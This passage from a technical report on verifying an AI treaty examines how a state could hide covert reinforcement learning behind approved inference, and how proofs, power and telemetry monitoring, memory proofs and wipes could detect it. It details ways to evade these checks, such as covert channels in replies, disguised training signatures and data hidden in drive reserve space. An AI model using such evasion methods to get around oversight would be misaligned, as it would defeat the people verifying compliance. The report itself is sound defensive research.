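If the replay machine belongs to the prover, the weights and prompts never reach the verifier's equipment. The verifier puts network taps around the machine and compares the hashes of what goes in and out with those recorded earlier. It cannot watch the program run, so it must rely on what it can measure from outside.

Reuter and colleagues' (2026) *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes such a property. The prover first freezes a commitment to its weights and inference code. Its work is then compartmentalized if all the traffic can be divided into pairs, each with an input x and an output y, such that

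size of x ≤ a, size of y ≤ b, and computing y from x takes at most c operations.

Every task has to start from the same frozen weights and code. The two sides choose a, b and c so that inference fits but training does not.

A very long request contains a million tokens, or about 2 megabytes at 17 bits per token. The limit *a* could therefore be 2 megabytes, and the limit *c* could be the computation needed to process a million tokens. Pretraining on a trillion tokens, a small run by current standards, would exceed both limits by a factor of at least a million.

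Cutting the run into a million small steps would not help the prover, because each step depends on the results of earlier steps. Those results are not in the frozen commitment, so they count as input. The training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up 8 to 16 terabytes, which is 4 to 8 million times the limit. Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass their protocols, even with an algorithm designed for the purpose.

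Reinforcement learning comes much closer to the limits, because a monitored rack needs only enough data to turn the frozen model into the current one.

| Extra input needed to generate a rollout | Size | Multiple of a 2 MB limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 1 TB | 500,000 |
| Compressed update | 3 GB | 1,500 |
| Rank-1 adapter on every block of weights | 244 MB | 120 |
| 1,000 earlier rollouts, to recompute one update | 100 MB | 50 |

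All of these fall outside the bounds, though the last two by much less than pretraining. Some also grow as the run continues. Each task starts from the frozen model, so it needs the total change since the model was frozen, and the rollouts behind 100 updates would take up 10 gigabytes. An adapter stays the same size however long training lasts. A rank-1 adapter that modified fewer than 1 in 100 blocks would fit into 2 megabytes, but experiments would be needed to show whether so small a change could improve a frontier model's work as an agent. A site that offered only 100,000-token requests could set the limit ten times lower.

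Rollouts from the frozen model would pass this check, as they pass ordinary replay. A prover could use hidden chips to train another model on these rollouts, or have the frozen model grade that model's attempts. Reuter and colleagues make their claim about a data center that performs the training run, but a prover with hidden chips would do the training on those chips instead.

Ownership of the replay machine causes another difficulty. The taps show which files the prover loaded, and the verifier can match their hashes to the approved list. But if the machine already held a covert checkpoint, it could reproduce false replies perfectly, so the verifier needs proof that the machine's memory was empty beforehand. Lucid, which builds on compartmentalization, also concedes that traffic limits give weaker assurance against entirely new training methods.

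### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a replay machine. The prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights. When a reply is challenged, the prover computes a proof that the committed model produces that reply from the original prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. To test whether A × B = C, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with n rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps and this test takes about n². Proof systems combine such tests with commitments that keep the numbers hidden. The test needs exact arithmetic, so the rounding on AI chips complicates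 it.

Producing a proof takes most of the computation. Rothblum, a cryptographer writing for the proof company Succinct, cites an estimate that proving a general computation takes ten thousand to a million times as much work as performing it. Many people concluded that proofs were impractical for large models.

Random challenges weaken that objection. If the overhead is a million-fold and the prover sets aside 0.1 percent of its computation for proofs, it can prove one token in a billion. If the verifier chooses which tokens to check after the replies are sent, the prover can falsify about a billion tokens before it should expect to be caught. At four bytes per token, that is only 4 gigabytes of hidden data over the whole period, or about 40,000 rollouts.

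An online discussion of Plan A showed that this estimate was too low. To prove a single token with little computation, the prover must treat one step of generation as a separate task. Each step produces both a new token and a new entry in the model's cache, so a false step can also contain a false cache entry of about 30 kilobytes. If caches are sent between racks, a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes.

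The prover could instead prove the whole reply from the prompt onward, which leaves no unexplained cache. But with 10,000 tokens of context, each challenge then takes 10,000 times as much computation. The prover could prove only one reply in a billion, and a billion false replies of that length contain 40 terabytes of text. At a million-fold overhead, tens of terabytes of data can go undetected with either method. That is enough for 10,000 updates of 3 gigabytes, or 400 million rollouts, so random challenges alone do not make proofs with this overhead sufficient to stop covert reinforcement learning.

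Lowering the overhead of proving helps in direct proportion. The next table assumes that each proof covers a whole reply of 10,000 tokens and that 0.1 percent of computation goes to proving.

| Overhead of proving | Share of replies proved | False text before a likely catch | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000-fold | 1 in 1 billion | 40 TB | 400 million |
| 10,000-fold | 1 in 10 million | 400 GB | 4 million |
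| 100-fold | 1 in 100,000 | 4 GB | 40,000 |

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype with an overhead close to that in the last row. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

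On one H100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's own comparison, that an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove the same number of tokens.

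Anthropic measured an overhead of roughly 70 to 95 times the graphics-processor time that vLLM, a widely used inference program, needed to process the same text. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with reading a prompt. Writing a reply is slower, so the overhead relative to that should be lower.

If proving an inference takes 100 times as much computation as running it, and 0.1 percent of computation goes to proofs, one covert rack sending out 1,060 false records a day would go undetected for about three months on average. Ten such racks would go undetected for nine days. Detection would be slower than with the replay server described earlier, but the verifier never handles the model's weights.

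*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to audit commercial AI services. It requires proofs for only a small random share of requests and reportedly reduces throughput by less than 1 percent. The method is designed to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model or overbill. A state hiding a training run would put far more effort into evasion than such providers.

### What FlashProve's proofs cover

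FlashProve proves statements about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic and often choose tokens partly at random. Researchers compared 192 stored replies from conventional inference with the integer model, without producing full proofs. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A treaty verifier therefore could not demand exact agreement from today's services, and a mismatch would not show that a provider had swapped the model.

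FlashProve also offers a looser scoring rule that accepts some departures from the first choice, which reopens the covert channel that exact replay would close. In an informal test on several small models, the gap between integer and floating-point versions left room for about 0.3 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, the whole example site could leak about 200,000 rollouts a day in replies that passed every check. More proofs would not reduce this figure.

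The prover could avoid the gap by serving the integer version to its customers, so that the recorded and proven replies come from the same arithmetic. This is plausible because developers already store weights as small integers to save memory, but someone would have to measure how it affects the speed and quality of a frontier service.

The other limits are ordinary engineering problems. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the average request in the usage figures cited earlier was 6,000 tokens and an agent's transcript may be 25,000. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights, a risk this version does not address.

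A verifier also has to trust the proof system. Developers of earlier systems have sometimes left a necessary condition out of their equations, which let a prover prove false statements undetected. FlashProve's developers guard against this with a slow verification program in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Lean confirms that this program accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. The fast version gave the same result on every test proof but has no such guarantee, and Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A treaty verifier could use the fast program for routine checks and the slow one for disputed results.

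A prover could hide data in the random numbers it chooses for a zero-knowledge proof, and a FlashProve proof is more than 4,000 times larger than the text it covers. Proofs should therefore also leave the building on a link that only the verifier can read.

*A system overview* treats proofs as a fallback to the isolated site, to be adopted if they mature. It predates FlashProve, which makes mature proofs look closer. A first agreement would still have to rely on physical isolation for long conversations, but could use proofs for short ones if the developer served a compatible model.

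### Why trusted chips are disputed

Many chips already include a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which keeps data hidden from the machine's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two main guarantees. The hardware isolates the computation, and it issues an attestation, which is a signed statement of which code it is running. Evaluations could run inside these existing enclaves. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells the technology, describes an arrangement in which an auditor supplies a test, a developer supplies its weights, and only the agreed results come out. Cankaya and colleagues point to related work on replaying challenged records in such settings.

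Enclaves need much less computation than proofs, but they require both sides to trust the chip. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls hardware auditability the biggest obstacle, since neither side can easily confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. A manufacturer could also give its own government the keys that sign attestations, so China would have reason to worry about relying on American chips. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports the technology, but says that its list of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the system for checking attestations does not work at scale.

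A more ambitious idea is to put the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules and issues receipts. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed making the design fully open source and robust to tampering, even by states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how receipts could show that an operator ran an approved model with the required safeguards. If this worked, the verifier would get nearly everything it wants from recomputation without exposing the prover's secrets. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the framework as still in early design, and new AI hardware takes years to reach data centers.

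*A system overview* recommends that researchers give very low priority to general-purpose chips that both rivals can trust. It cites nuclear arms-control researchers' failure, over three decades, to build mutually trusted electronics beyond very simple circuits, and an experiment that hid a malicious change in a chip without adding any components. These are strong reasons not to rely on trusted chips for a first agreement. Enclaves could still add protection inside the isolated room, where breaking one would expose secrets only to machines that have almost no way to send them out.

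## Accounting for compute and memory, and erasing checkpoints

A replay or a proof can show that the declared model wrote a particular reply, but not what else the rack was doing at the time. The rack could have been generating rollouts as well. These can train a model on hidden chips only if they leave the rack, but the checks on outgoing text let some unapproved data through. At a leak rate of 0.1 bits per token, the example site could send out the selected rollouts from about 63 racks.

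If the verifier could show that declared work used 99 percent of the site's capacity, the prover would have only ten racks' worth left, enough for about 10,600 such rollouts a day. The prover could still fill the channel by keeping more of the rollouts it generated, but the extra ones would be less useful for training.

The verifier can look for spare capacity in either the processors or the memory. It can also erase the memory so often that new weights never finish arriving.

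### Adding up the computation

The verifier can re-run a sample of declared requests, measure how much computation they need, and compare the total with what the machines could have done. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls this method proof of work, and Baker and colleagues call it compute accounting. *notes on software based compute usage verification* treats it as the cryptographic problem of whether a chip's owner can prove that the chip does little besides an allowed computation.

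The difficulty is that chips rarely work at their theoretical peak. The share of the peak that they achieve is called utilization, and Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from under 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. To convert declared work into machine time, the verifier has to assume a figure:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

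A rack of 100 chips provides 2,400 chip-hours a day. Suppose the declared requests would take 960 chip-hours at peak speed. If the verifier assumes 40 percent utilization, the requests account for all 2,400 chip-hours. If it assumes 50 percent, they account for only 1,920, leaving a fifth of the rack's time unexplained.

If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization and an honest prover's software achieves only 40 percent, the prover appears to be cheating. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the prover has secretly improved its software to reach 50 percent, the prover can use a fifth of the rack for other work. To account for 95 percent of the machine time, the verifier would have to know the achievable utilization to within about 5 percent.

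Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but realistic figure, based on what others have achieved with similar tasks and machines. The verifier could then help the prover reach that figure, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival, but they expect the efficiency gains to be limited.

The verifier could instead estimate the total from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips consume by the number of operations they perform per joule. This method suits inference better than training, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and so perform more operations than the model requires. During inference, they normally perform only the required operations.

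But operations per joule vary with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed, the cooling and the age of the chip. When Meta trained Llama 3, training throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. A verifier trying to account for 99 percent of the computation would have to correct for effects that small.

A power reading may therefore fit several different amounts of work. Baker and colleagues illustrate the risk with two servers. Based on the power readings, the first could have done either 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, and the second either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 units of each task, which fits both readings, but it actually did 200 units of each and left half of the work undeclared. The verifier can prevent this by accepting a declaration only if the declared work would use the machines, as a group,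 reasonably efficiently.

Taking the measurements is easier. Standard electricity meters can measure the power used by a whole building or by each server. Seals and cameras would deter tampering, and inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and backup generators. Measuring each chip separately would reduce the error, because the verifier would not have to subtract the power used by fans, switches and ordinary processors, but it could require fitting a sensor between every chip and its power supply, or about 100,000 sensors at the example site.

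### Why generation leaves processors idle

Inference also has a problem that better meters would not solve. To generate each token of a reply, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and reading a weight takes much longer than doing the arithmetic with it.

Suppose reading all the weights takes 5 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one conversation takes 0.02 milliseconds. A rack that handles 100 conversations together reads the weights once for all of them and does 2 milliseconds of arithmetic. Its processors are busy only 40 percent of the time, even though the rack is generating text as fast as its memory allows. Reading a prompt keeps the processors busier, because the model can work on thousands of tokens at once.

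An honest rack may leave most of its arithmetic capacity unused, and the verifier cannot tell by adding up operations whether the rest was idle or doing something covert. The verifier could require padding, filling the idle time with dummy calculations whose results it can check. These calculations would have to use a lot of arithmetic and very little memory.

If the padding fitted perfectly into the gaps, it would use more electricity but wouldn't slow inference. If the rack had to alternate between inference and padding, raising utilization from 40 to 80 percent would leave only a third of its time for inference. Reaching 95 percent would make inference 12 times slower, and reaching 99 percent would make it 60 times slower. Real software would fall somewhere between these two cases. One commentator on Plan A doubted that padding could reach 99 percent without slowing inference more than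 tenfold, but nobody seems to have measured the slowdown.

Idle processors are less useful to the prover than they appear, because generating covert rollouts also requires reading weights from memory. But if the covert model differs from the declared one only by a small adapter, the rack could process rollouts in the same batch as customers' requests and read the shared weights once for both. Exact replay would only sometimes reveal the larger batch. Each rollout would still need its own memory, so memory is a better thing to measure.

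### Recognizing workloads from telemetry and power

Baker and colleagues also describe an alternative to counting operations, in which the verifier measures the pattern of a chip's activity over time and counts only the hours when that pattern matches declared work.

The largest test of such patterns used the chips' telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data on nine types of Nvidia hardware, from a laptop chip to the B200. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they trained the classifier without one type of chip and then tested it on that type, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4 percent.

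Training is recognizable partly because it uses more energy than inference. After running the model on some text (the forward pass), the chips must calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much computation as processing them. A prover can spread this energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

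Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retrained the classifier to detect them. The classifier detected every family once it was trained on examples. It also detected disguised training across several chips at least 99.6 percent of the time without being trained on that particular disguise. The hardest disguises to detect came from an attacker who knew how the classifier worked. The classifier detected these 43 to 87 percent of the time when it had not been trained on them.

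About 3 percent of the honest work in the undisguised tests was wrongly classified as training. If that rate applied to every 30-second interval, a single chip doing only honest work would cause about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

The more basic objection is that the prover's software reports these readings. A prover that owns the machines could invent them or replay a recording of honest inference. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and a secure way to start the monitoring software. Telemetry therefore needs the kind of trusted chip that a first agreement between rivals would probably have to do without.

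### Measuring from outside the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took millions of measurements a second, rather than using the chip's own readings. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computation with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

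The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the weights, a step limited by memory speed. The researchers tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. A classifier trained on three of them detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when training changed only a small adapter and the operator mixed it with a lot of inference. The classifier detected that case 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an added rule that checks for the drop in power.

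These slowdowns are small compared with the 1,000-fold target. A disguise that escaped detection would reduce the prover's training speed by at most about two-thirds, so this kind of monitoring is valuable only if it detects disguises. The detection rates are per five-second recording, and a verifier would make thousands of recordings a day, but a disguise that evades the classifier once may evade it repeatedly.

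Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the supply current while the chip does only the declared work, and later flags anything that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training that ran in the capacity left over by inference. Running continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

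The weak point is the reference recording. If inspectors forget to include idle periods, they will notice because the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip is idle. But they may not notice if the operator trains during the recording. Kimpson found that adding 18 intervals of training to 340 intervals of honest work, or a minute and a half in about half an hour, was enough to stop the method from detecting one of the hidden runs, without any extra false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that only the declared model is in memory during the recording.

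Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than the example site's, and the tests did not include an operator who adapts to the detector. An informal demonstration suggests that an operator could adapt. A commentator had an AI model write a small training program that varied the size of its calculations so that the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The match was decent but not perfect, and it is not known whether such control could also imitate the fast fluctuations that the current probes measure.

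For covert reinforcement learning, a bigger problem than any of these disguises is that the classifiers are designed to detect training, while the monitored racks would only be generating rollouts. The racks would run no backward passes and update no weights, and a chip generating a covert rollout should draw power in much the same way as one generating a customer's reply.

Power measurements could still help if the verifier compared them with the log of declared requests. If a rack drew full power for an hour but the log showed few requests, the operator would need to explain why. However, the verifier would again have the problem of estimating how much work each request takes. An external probe could be more useful as a second check for racks that train models outright, especially since it does not expose weights or customers' data.

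### Proving that memory is full

Memory is easier to account for than computation because a machine's memory has a fixed size, whereas its speed depends on the task. In a proof of memory, the verifier makes the prover fill all the spare space and then checks that the filling is there:

1. The verifier sends a short random number, called a seed.

2. The prover's machines use it to generate enough data to fill their memory. The calculation is deliberately slow.

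3. The verifier asks for the contents of random locations and allows only a very short time for each answer. A machine that has discarded the data cannot regenerate it in time.

4. The verifier calculates the same pieces from the seed and compares them.

Clymer works out how complete the filling has to be. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes (GB) each has 19,200 GB of fast memory. To rule out a hidden model of 1 GB, the verifier must account for all but

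1 / 19,200 = 0.005 percent

of the memory. This is far stricter than anything that compute accounting could achieve, but random sampling makes it feasible. The formula for catching false records also gives the number of questions needed to reveal a gap in the filling.

| What the prover wants to hide | Share of the rack's memory | Questions for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (full checkpoint) | 5.2% | 56 |
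| 3 GB (compressed update) | 0.016% | 19,000 |
| 1 GB (Clymer's example) | 0.005% | 58,000 |
| 244 MB (rank-1 adapter) | 0.0013% | 240,000 |
| 100 MB (stress test) | 0.0005% | 580,000 |

Even 580,000 questions would take less than ten minutes at a thousandth of a second each. The limiting factor is the memory that the prover cannot fill because the operating system, the drivers and the chips' built-in software need it.

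A full proof would leave no memory for serving customers, so a working rack has to divide its memory between the declared model, the caches for current conversations, and filler. The verifier knows what the weights should be, so it can query them like any other data, and it can reconstruct the caches by replaying the declared requests. But weights are not random, so they may compress slightly. If the prover could losslessly compress 1 TB of weights by 1 percent, it would gain 10 GB of hidden space, enough for three compressed updates. A proof taken during normal service is therefore unlikely to rule out a small hidden update.

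It could still limit how many rollouts a rack generates. Each of the example site's racks has room for the model and the caches of about 24,000 long rollouts, at 750 megabytes per cache. If the verifier could show that no more than 1 percent of the memory was unexplained, the prover could fit only a 3-gigabyte update and about 250 rollouts in that memory, roughly 1 percent of what the rack could otherwise handle. The prover could fit more rollouts by compressing the caches or generating shorter rollouts, but it would have difficulty using much more than 1 percent of the rack's capacity.

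This seems to be memory accounting's main advantage over proof of work, since it does not matter whether the processors are idle. Clymer initially thought both were probably practical but had many snags. In his later note, he singled out proof of memory, along with recomputation, as probably workable. *A system overview* includes memory pinging, a version of proof of memory, as an optional addition to network taps.

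### How wiping stops checkpoints from accumulating

In a memory wipe, the prover uses the same technique to overwrite all of the rack's memory with the verifier's random data. After the check, the rack reloads the declared model over a fast connection that admits only approved weights, and service resumes.

Any covert weights then have to arrive again through the ordinary, capped connection. The most that a rack can receive between two wipes is

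bandwidth limit × time between wipes

One minute is enough to upload 6 megabytes at 100 kilobytes a second, or 600 megabytes at 10 megabytes a second. If an update is larger than the amount that can be sent in one minute, the upload never finishes, however long the prover keeps trying.

Wipes also make uploads larger, unless the prover uses an adapter. If a rack still has yesterday's covert checkpoint, the prover only has to upload the changes since then, but after a wipe the prover has to upload every change since training began.

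Wiping the rack still helps when the interval between wipes is slightly longer than the upload. At 1 megabyte a second, a 3-gigabyte update takes 50 minutes. If the verifier wiped the rack after every hour of service, the covert model could run for only ten minutes in each hour. That would cut the number of rollouts to a sixth, and many long agent tasks would not finish.

A wipe would also set back covert pretraining, because it would erase all the training a rack had done since it last exchanged updates with the other racks.

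Clymer points out that the bound applies to today's models. To fit through a one-minute gap at 100 kilobytes a second, a 100-gigabyte model would have to consist of about 20,000 independent experts of 5 megabytes each. He knows of no work that has split a near-frontier model so finely without losing performance, but he sees no strong argument that it is impossible.

### Amodo Design's erasure test

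Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the most detailed public attempt to build this. The firm wanted a wipe that takes minutes and does not require the verifier to trust the prover's hardware.

Amodo considered sending the random data over the network, but estimated that the 500 terabytes needed for a whole rack, presumably mostly for disks, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. It chose instead to have the machines generate the data themselves, using a program that calculates a long series of labels. Each label is a hash of its own position and several earlier labels, so nobody can produce it without first calculating those earlier labels. Labels near the beginning are easy to recalculate, so the program stores only the harder ones.

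The time limit has to be shorter than the time it takes to recalculate a label. Amodo allows one millisecond, which it considers a safe overestimate of how long an honest reply takes. The server's ordinary processor can calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, so Amodo designed the series so that every stored label takes at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. A cheater with the same processor would miss the deadline. The short limit also leaves little time to fetch the answer from another machine.

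Speed was a problem at first. Filling 130 gibibytes of ordinary memory with one long series would have taken about 61 hours, because the program had to calculate roughly 2,000 labels for every one it kept. Splitting the memory into many small pieces, each with its own series, made the work much faster. (Amodo's original post left out part of the security requirement, and the firm later corrected its results.)

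Amodo first ran the complete procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured the method's speed on a server with H200 chips. Scaled up, these measurements imply that the method would take about 43 minutes on one tray of a newer GB200 system, not counting disks.

Disks are much slower. Amodo's 1-terabyte test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed after about 12 gibibytes and averaged only 160 mebibytes a second. Filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take about 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this. Some later accounts of the test give two figures for a whole rack, 24 hours and 43 minutes, but both are extrapolated from smaller machines. If every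 tray in a rack could work at the same time, the rack might take no longer than one tray.

They would have to work at the same time, because a prover that could wipe one disk or tray after another could move its data elsewhere before each wipe. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

It is also unclear how much data would survive. Amodo expects to get the unwipeable part below 1 gibibyte in total by using a minimal operating system. If that figure is for a whole rack, it would just about meet Clymer's 0.005 percent. If it is for each tray, a rack with 18 trays could keep up to 18 gibibytes, enough for several compressed updates.

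Solid-state drives make this worse, because they contain reserve storage that the server can't normally address. One commentator calculated from Amodo's figures that a rack might have about 110 terabytes of it, which a prover could use by reprogramming the drives. That is enough for 110 full checkpoints at the example site. A treaty would do better to keep drives out of the monitored racks and supply approved weights from a separate store. Inference can run without local disks, but Amodo lists how to design such a data center as an open question.

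### The cost in service time

A rack that serves customers for time T and then spends time w on the wipe loses w / (T + w) of its time. The next table compares this loss with how much data can arrive between wipes. It sets w to Amodo's estimate of 43 minutes and to a more optimistic 6 minutes, which is about how long it would take to send 19.2 terabytes of random data into the rack's fast memory over a 400-gigabit link.

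| Service between wipes | Can arrive at 100 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 10 MB/s | Time lost, 43-minute wipe | Time lost, 6-minute wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 MB | 60 MB | 600 MB | 98% | 86% |
| 5 minutes | 30 MB | 300 MB | 3 GB | 90% | 55% |
| 50 minutes | 300 MB | 3 GB | 30 GB | 46% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 2.9 GB | 29 GB | 288 GB | 8% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 8.6 GB | 86 GB | 864 GB | 3% | 0.4% |

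Wipes work best with the tightest bandwidth limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, wiping every eight hours would be just often enough to prevent a 3-gigabyte update from arriving, and the example site would need about 90 extra racks to make up for the lost time. At 1 megabyte a second, stopping the same update would use up almost half of the site's capacity with a 43-minute wipe, or about a tenth with a 6-minute one. At 10 megabytes a second, even the 6-minute wipe would use up more than half.

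A wipe that took 24 hours would be far too slow. A rack that served customers for a day between wipes would be out of service half the time, and a 3-gigabyte update could still reach it even at the lowest limit.

The 6-minute figure leaves out the memory of the rack's ordinary processors and the time for checking. More links would make the transfer faster. The old high-speed network between racks could carry the random data if it connected each rack only to the verifier's equipment. Another suggestion is to cut the power, since most fast memory loses its contents without it. The verifier would then have to check that the rack had no batteries and that any memory that survives a power cut was too small to matter.

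Racks could take turns being wiped, so that the service never stopped. A prover might move covert weights to a neighboring rack before a wipe, but the weights could return only through the capped connection, which would take as long as uploading them again from outside. Customers would notice some delays, because a wipe deletes the caches of ongoing conversations and the model has to process the text again.

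Wiping memory every few minutes would need hardware and software that nobody has demonstrated. Clymer rated memory wipes as possibly impractical, mainly because a verifier cannot be sure how much memory a developer's machines contain. Less frequent wipes could be useful sooner, for example to show that a prover's replay machine is empty before each session. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up only 3 percent of a ten-rack replay server's time. Inspectors could use the same procedure before recording a declared model's power signature.

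## Checking what approved inference is used for

Replay does not show why anyone asked for a reply. A prover could therefore have the declared model attempt thousands of programming problems, send the attempts out as ordinary replies, and train another model on the best ones in a hidden data center. Every record would pass replay. The racks would hold only approved weights, so bandwidth caps and memory wipes would have nothing to obstruct, and compute accounting would count the work as declared inference.

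A rack at the example site can generate about 17,000 long rollouts a day. If a tenth of the site's traffic came from customers secretly working for the prover, the 100 racks serving them would produce 1.7 million rollouts a day, or about 106,000 after keeping one in 16. That is more than the 67,000 a day that could leak through a replay tolerance of 0.1 bits per token, and the prover would not have to hide these rollouts in other text.

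### What a fixed model can teach

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model that generates the rollouts improves during training. Here it stays the same, and only the hidden model improves. This hurts the developer most on hard tasks, because the fixed model never gets better at them.

| Fixed model's success rate on a task | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Successes per rack per day |
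|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 3,400 |
| 1% | 15% | 170 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 17 |

If the developer updates the model during the run, a task that starts in the bottom row can move up as the model learns from easier tasks. With a fixed model, the developer still needs about 1,000 attempts per success on that task throughout the run.

The policy lag also keeps growing, so each rollout would become less and less useful for the common training methods. The developer could switch to imitation, which makes every token in the selected attempts more likely, but simple imitation doesn't use the failed attempts.

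Evidence that a model's outputs help to train other models comes mostly from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American labs so closely. Distillation is only part of how they follow, because they also benefit from published ideas, proven efficiency gains and stolen secrets. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could widen to nine months, but it is hard to tell how much of that would be due to new defenses against distillation and how much to tighter chip controls.

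These estimates describe developers catching up with a better model. A prover under a treaty already has the declared model and can copy it to the hidden site, so training another model just to imitate it gains nothing. To get beyond the declared model, the prover has to select its better outputs and train on those. If the model solves a task 20 percent of the time, a grader can pick out the correct solutions, and a model trained on them might succeed much more often. If the model almost never solves a task, there are few correct solutions to train on.

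Rollouts from a fixed model should therefore be most useful for making a model reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do. That could still be a large part of the benefit of a short training run. A developer could measure how large by training on one checkpoint's selected rollouts until progress stopped, then comparing the result with an ordinary run from the same starting point. The verifier could use this comparison to decide how much effort to put into checking what approved inference is used for.

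The declared model could also grade the hidden model's attempts, but this would help much less. Scoring took 7 percent of the run in the *RollPacker* timings, and the hidden chips would still have to generate all the rollouts.

### Rules on customers and outputs

A verifier could start by separating inference for outside customers from the developer's internal use, and limiting the internal use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring American companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70 percent, on inference for outside customers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on companies' compute for internal research. An inference-only agreement could set a stricter limit on internal use, since developers would need internal inference mainly to run and monitor the service.

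The AI Futures Project also warns that an outside company could act as a customer, generate rollouts or other training data, and sell the graded results back to the developer. The developer could also train on its own logs of customer traffic. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses a related loophole by counting all the compute a developer uses to develop a final system, including compute used for distillation. Under that rule, the compute used to generate rollouts would count toward training the hidden model, although someone would still have to find the model.

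These rules are easier to enforce on a company than on a state. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough for domestic regulation if penalties were harsh, though it prefers auditors with the access of a privileged employee. A state could set up its own customers and order them to keep quiet, so a treaty verifier would need to know who the largest customers are and what they do with the replies. If the verifier investigated every account that used more than 0.1 percent of the example site's capacity, a prover who wanted a tenth of that capacity would need at least 100 convincing front companies.

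The treaty could also restrict what leaves the rack. Tom's Hardware notes that developers make distillation harder by obscuring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. If that text could not leave the rack, the replies would be less useful for training. But an agent would still have to send out its commands, which may contain much of what a trainer wants.

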